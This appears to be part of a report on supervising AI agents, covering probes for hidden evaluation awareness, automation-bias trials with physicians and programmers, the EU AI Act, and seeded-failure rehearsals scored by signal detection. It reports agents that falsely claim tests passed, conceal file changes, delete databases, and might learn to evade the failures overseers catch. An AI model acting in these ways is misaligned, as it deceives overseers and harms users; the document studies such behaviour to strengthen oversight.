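One common method is a probe. Researchers record internal activity in examples with and without the property they are looking for, find a pattern that separates the two, and measure how strongly new activity matches it. They can then suppress the pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. For example, Anthropic monitored Mythos 5's internal activity for awareness of tests that the model had not put into words, and suppressed internal representations of that awareness. Its analyses also indicated that when the model took reckless actions, it internally represented them as transgressions, which is information a trace can leave out.

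This is real progress towards a display, but an annunciation has to work during ordinary operation, where the state of interest may be rare. Suppose a warning light catches 90% of the actions an agent takes in some dangerous state and wrongly lights up for 1% of the others. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones, and the light catches 90. It also comes on for 999 harmless ones. Only about one warning in twelve is real, and an overseer who checks eleven false alarms for each real one will probably stop checking. (The rates are invented. A developer could still use such a light to choose which actions a second, slower check should examine.)

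The light would also show only an estimate. RETARD on the 737 was ambiguous, but it appeared because the software had entered one of two definite modes. A probe responds to a pattern that matched the researchers' examples but may also match other things. When Anthropic suppressed grader awareness in coding exercises, the way the model communicated changed too, so the intervention did not affect grader awareness alone. A probe can only detect what someone has thought to look for, and the developer has to check that it still works on each new model.

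Interpretability is therefore currently more useful to developers testing a model than to people watching an agent at work. The products described above show users notices about fallbacks and missing checks, but none of these notices reports an internal state.

### Pilots don't know every state either

The contrast with aviation is easy to exaggerate, because pilots also supervise airliners safely without complete knowledge of the aircraft's states. Airliners have more combinations of modes than any pilot can rehearse, and many qualified pilots cannot explain common automation surprises.

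Some of the best procedures, such as setting an aircraft's nose angle and thrust to known values or responding to a reactor's symptoms, don't require the operator to know the system's state. An overseer can similarly check which files, payments and messages an AI agent has changed. Revoking the agent's database password has the same effect whether or not the model treats the situation as a possible test.

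But those procedures rely on physics that stays the same when the software changes. Reactor engineers could reduce safety to six functions because every reactor of that design has the same core to cool. An AI agent may sort photographs in the morning and edit a payroll in the afternoon, and each task has different things to keep safe. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their sequences of actions and failures in advance.

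Wang and colleagues also note that research on mode errors dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, who could look at a display again, whereas an agent's user may be an ordinary person who learns of a mistake after the agent has made it. In 38 of the 695 incidents, users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. Because the incidents were publicly reported ones, this count does not show how common the problem is. One user asked an agent to tidy his desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. In another incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for almost any overseer to intervene, even with a perfect display.

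The main difference is that a learned system may have no fixed set of states to teach operators. A mode is a group of situations that the machine's designers decided it should treat alike. Nobody made such decisions for a language model, whose behaviour depends on its training and on everything in the conversation so far. "Evaluation awareness" may be a useful and measurable category without a sharp boundary, like "stormy" as a description of weather. For now, an analyst can apply the formal comparison of machine and operator to an agent's settings and permissions, but not to the model inside.

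Researchers can already detect evaluation awareness, suppress it and observe a difference in behaviour, which is evidence that it is real. If they find a small number of such states that persist from one model to the next, instructors could teach them much as they teach modes. Until then, it makes sense to teach settings and permissions as modes, and evaluation awareness as a reason to distrust good test results.

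## Training people to oversee AI systems

An overseer who can't read an AI system's internal state still has to judge its output. The most direct test of whether people with AI training can judge that output comes from medicine.

### Trained physicians and wrong advice

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial to measure automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan took part in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

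Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could, if they wished, consult recommendations from the model GPT-4o and their usual reference sources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians marked the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from.

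| Measure | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points means a loss of about 23 points per flawed case.

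Twenty hours of training did not stop physicians from following bad advice, but the trial can't measure the course's effect because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done much worse or just the same. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 of its participants were trained.

The comparison between sound and flawed advice also mixes two effects. Physicians in the flawed group saw wrong answers and also missed out on three right ones. No group worked alone, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the wrong answers and how much from the missing right ones.

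### A warning beside each answer

In June 2026 the same group posted a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One arm saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two cues. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was a rating of the recommendation for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light and averaged across three language models from different families.

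The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real, but it could be small. The researchers tested both cues together, so the result doesn't show whether the general figure or the traffic light raised the scores.

The trial does not show that displays work better than training, because it did not compare them. Both groups were trained, and the cues were added to that training. Feary's experiment with airline pilots had the same limitation, since nobody in it used the new display without the training. The two ChatGPT trials used different versions of the model and compared different things, so their results do not show that the cues recovered half of the 14 points lost in the first trial.

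Like a second altimeter, the traffic light is useful only if it doesn't fail together with what it checks. The researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so the three other models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, perhaps because a case closely resembles a more common disease, the other models may well make it too. The light would then reassure the physician, much as the hand-plotted chart on the *Royal Majesty* confirmed the faulty map. A trial using the model's own mistakes would show how much of the benefit remains.

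Some displays make checking easier without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied people who checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. When people used the usual long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that mattered. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but were about as accurate as before. One possible reason is that the traffic light marked which answers physicians should doubt, whereas this interface left users to work that out. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

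### Explaining how the model works

A course for overseers could spend hours on how language models work. Kieras and Bovair found that knowing how a conventional machine works helped people when they could use that knowledge to work out what to do. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues tested the idea on an AI writing assistant in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) and found no sign that explaining how the assistant worked improved oversight.

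Researchers recruited 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants and gave each of them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with one. When the writer pressed a key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had programmed it to put a grammar or spelling mistake into two of every five suggestions. Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model produces the suggestions and how the program filters them.

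The longer video improved people's understanding of the system. But their finished letters had significantly more errors per word, as counted by Grammarly, and they accepted more of the faulty suggestions per word. Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much. Being told that the assistant filtered its suggestions could also have made the suggestions look as if somebody had already checked them.

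There are several reasons to doubt that the explanation did harm:

- In a pilot with eight people, the result went the other way. Faulty suggestions made up 22% of those accepted by people with the shorter description and 11% for those with the longer one.
- In the main experiment, the difference in that same measure was not statistically significant.
- Only 42% of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others, and Grammarly also counted mistakes that the writers made themselves.
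- The two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and their letters were equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

The experiment is better evidence that the explanation failed to help, which is not surprising, because knowing how a program filters its suggestions doesn't help anyone spot a misspelled word. Telling an overseer that an agent sometimes reports that tests passed when it never ran them gives her a reason to open the test log, while telling her that the model predicts likely next words doesn't suggest any particular check.

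### Programmers and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced where oversight of a coding agent breaks down. They gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short tasks to complete with the agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it had a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the requirements but passed the check. They told participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

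In one task, the agent's program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should then be zero, while rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

Each of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result could go wrong at several points:

| Step | Tasks that got this far |
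|---|---|
| The participant checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| The check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant understood the evidence | 30 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without a check aimed at a specific risk.)

Participants most often failed by checking something irrelevant, so an instructor who only told trainees to check more would miss the main problem. Participants' confidence was also a poor warning sign. In 34 of 43 failed tasks, they had rated their confidence that the solution was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

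People who often used AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did. Success rates rose with Python skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that overseers need to know the work itself, and that frequent use of agents does not replace this knowledge.

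After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made additional checks about as often as before, but more of them recognised the defect. An instructor would hope for this from a debriefing, but every participant got the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice. One participant said the results made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". That suspicion might fade over months of ordinary work.

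The suspicion may fade much sooner than that. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people did those 11 tasks, so the result justifies further research but not yet a rule for planning exercises.

None of this evidence comes from a trial of training, and as of early October 2026 nobody appears to have published a trial comparing trained and untrained overseers of AI agents. Other studies have an untrained group but measure something else. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of how AI literacy affects persuasion by AI, compared people who had role-played the training of a language model with a control group. The trained group scored higher on a general AI literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4), but not significantly higher on the item about recognising AI persuasion. A course can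 evidently raise general scores without improving the ability the job requires.

### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Even good training may not last if the job undermines it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent repeatedly asks for permission, and because most of its requests are harmless, the user stops reading them closely. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep the user in practice. When something goes wrong, the user is less skilled than before and doesn't know what state the task is in.

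So far this resembles an airline pilot's situation, but Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their models, whereas an autothrottle isn't adjusted according to which faults pilots overlook. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, the training may favour reports that are easy to skim and leave out problems.

Decades of research support the claim that people monitor reliable automation poorly. Loss of skill is harder to establish, and the colonoscopy studies of it conflict. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk but do not demonstrate it in a working product.

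They want developers and employers to share the job of supporting overseers, and propose more than twenty measures, including these:

| Problem | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| The overseer adopts the agent's view before forming her own | She records her own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| She approves requests out of habit | The agent presents related changes together and asks only about decisions that need a person |
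| Her skill fades | She regularly does the task without AI |
| Her attention lapses without anyone noticing | The employer schedules breaks and plants known errors to see whether she catches them |
| She has a reason to approve | Somebody who does not benefit from the approval reviews the work |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Using the data this way would also spoil the measurement, because an overseer who knows that every missed error counts against her can protect herself by flagging everything.

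One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives its user pages to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The programmers did better in their second round, which suggests that people can adapt quickly, but they had learned what they missed, and in ordinary work an overseer may never find that out.

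Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no interface removes fatigue or bad incentives. The traffic-light trial gives the objection some support, because a display improved the judgement of people who were already trained. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface shows that a display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate.

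The last objection is that developers will align AI systems so well that nobody has to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while people already use agents. Training on human ratings won't necessarily produce such alignment either if the raters have stopped checking carefully. The position paper makes a good case that oversight needs support, but it does not test whether the proposed measures, alone or together, help people catch more of an agent's errors.

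### Dividing the work of oversight

Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on the person who uses the agent, while *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) looks at the whole organisation around that person. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity, which means somebody has to assign people to it, train them, and give them the means to intervene. It measures effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, so an approval button helps only if the person pressing it can prevent or reduce harm.

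In their framework, oversight can be effective in three increasingly demanding ways, and each calls for a different kind of training:

- The person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. She has to practise the task unaided.
- The person detects the AI's errors and decides whether to override it. She has to practise on output that contains errors.
- The person and the AI together do better than either would alone. She also has to learn when to leave good output as it is.

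Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight among several people. In their example, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects the report on each patient, a system designer watches for a decline in accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. A radiologist on a busy shift can't be expected to notice that the tool has become slightly less accurate since last month. Training her to notice would be a waste because the designer could see the decline in the collected results.

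The European Union's AI Act turns parts of this into law. As Gaube and colleagues explain, Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output and override it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 4, in its original 2024 wording, applied more widely and required providers and users of AI systems to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Commission proposed softening that duty in 2025, so employers should check the amended text before relying on the original.

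According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. None of the three articles sets a number of training hours or a share of errors an overseer must catch. An employer could point to a 20-hour course like the one the physicians took without knowing whether its staff can spot a wrong answer.

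### A rehearsal with seeded failures

An employer can test its overseers by mixing known failures with sound work and seeing which failures they catch. In an invented example, a company uses an AI agent to reconcile invoices and write small accounting programs. An instructor prepares 200 finished runs, 10 of which contain a failure, and puts them in a copy of the company's system that has no connection to real accounts.

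Here are four of the failures and one of the sound runs:

| What the agent did | What its report looks like | The check that settles it | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored refunds in a total | All tests passed | Enter a charge and an equal refund | Send the program back |
| Never ran the tests | All tests passed | Open the test log | Run the tests and review the agent's other claims |
| Changed files in planning mode | A tidy plan, with no mention of the changes | List the files that changed | Remove write access and restore the files |
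| Summarised a contract that somebody had deleted | A fluent summary | Open the contract | Reject the summary |
| Deleted a temporary file it had made itself | A deletion in the list of actions | Compare the files before and after the run | Let the agent continue |

All 200 runs are recordings. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes ten hours, which the company can spread over two weeks. Three minutes is about as long as the overseer would have for each run at work. She writes down her verdict and her evidence for each run before she learns the answer, so that the instructor can see whether a correct verdict came from a good check or a lucky guess.

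Most of the programmers who missed a silent defect had checked something, so the debriefing has to show the operator which check would have exposed each failure she missed. A later test should use new failures.

To practise intervening, an overseer needs a few live exercises in which she stops an agent, removes its access and repairs what it has done. The employer can also plant occasional failures in everyday work, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. Someone else then has to remove each one before it does harm, whether or not the overseer has caught it.

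### Scoring the rehearsal

Suppose the overseer catches 7 of the 10 failures and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 sound runs. Her hit rate, the share of failures she catches, is 70%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of sound runs she flags, is 10%. The two rates need to be read together, because an overseer who flagged everything would have a perfect hit rate.

Sensitivity, often written d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two. In the standard model, each run seems more or less suspicious to the overseer, and she flags it if her suspicion exceeds some threshold. Her levels of suspicion for sound runs form a bell curve. Those for failures form a second curve of the same width, centred at a higher level of suspicion. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.

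She flags 10% of sound runs, so her threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the sound-run curve. She flags 70% of failures, so the centre of the failure curve is 0.52 standard deviations above her threshold. Her sensitivity is 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.8. Guessing would give a sensitivity of 0.

In the rehearsal, 7 of her 26 flags (27%) were right. That share drops when failures are rarer, as with the invented warning light for an agent's dangerous states. If 1 run in 100 fails, 10,000 runs contain 100 failures. She catches 70 of them but also flags 990 of the 9,900 sound runs, so only 70 of her 1,060 flags, or about 7%, are right.

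She can change this by being more or less suspicious, but that moves only the threshold and leaves her sensitivity at 1.8:

| How readily she flags | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Failures caught in 10,000 runs | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the slightest doubt | 90% | 30% | 90 | 2,970 | 3% |
| As in the rehearsal | 70% | 10% | 70 | 990 | 7% |
| Only on strong evidence | 30% | 1% | 30 | 99 | 23% |

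If a course raised an operator's hit rate from 70% to 90% but also raised her false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%, it would only have made her more suspicious, even though it would look successful from the hit rate alone. If her hit rate rose by the same amount while her false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, her sensitivity would have risen to about 2.6, and she would be better at telling failures from sound work.

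The best threshold depends on how much work or disruption each flag causes and how serious the failures are. If each flag leads to a five-minute check by a colleague, the 1,060 flags take about 88 hours and catch 70 failures, or an hour and a quarter per failure. That is little time to spend catching a failure that could wipe a customer database, but a lot for a misspelled label. If each flag instead shut down the agent for a day, the disruption would soon lead the company to tell the operator to stop flagging.

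Ten failures are also too few to judge one person's ability. If an operator detects 7 of the 10, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Even if her false-alarm rate is exactly 10%, her sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.8. The company can still use her result to choose what she should practise next.

### Do seeded failures resemble real ones?

A score from a rehearsal applies only to failures like the ones in it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. An instructor could therefore make the same group look strong or weak by choosing different defects. The pilot tests had not revealed this difference, so instructors can't rely on their own sense of how hard a failure is to find.

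Seeded failures also tend to be ones people can think of, and often ones they can grade without dispute. Rismani and colleagues chose spelling and grammar mistakes because they are clear and easy to correct. A real agent may do competent work on the wrong problem because it misunderstood the request, and experts may disagree about whether that is a failure.

Half of the flawed group's cases in the physician trial contained an error, and 5% of the runs in the hypothetical rehearsal fail. People who see failures that often stay alert, as pilots do in a simulator. An operator who sees one failure in a hundred runs, and rarely hears about the ones she missed, may do worse than her score predicts.

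Failures taken from the company's own logs, or from the examples in a system card, are more realistic than invented ones. But logs, like incident reports, leave out the failures that nobody noticed, and the failures they do record come from older models. Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model could learn which failures its users tend to catch. The remaining failures would then look less and less like the ones operators had trained on.

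The company can check for this by having an expert examine a random sample of the runs that the overseer passed. In the example, she passes 8,940 of 10,000 runs, and 30 of those contain a failure. The expert would have to examine about 300 passed runs to find one failure, which is slow and expensive. But each failure found is one that a trained overseer missed, so it belongs in the next rehearsal.
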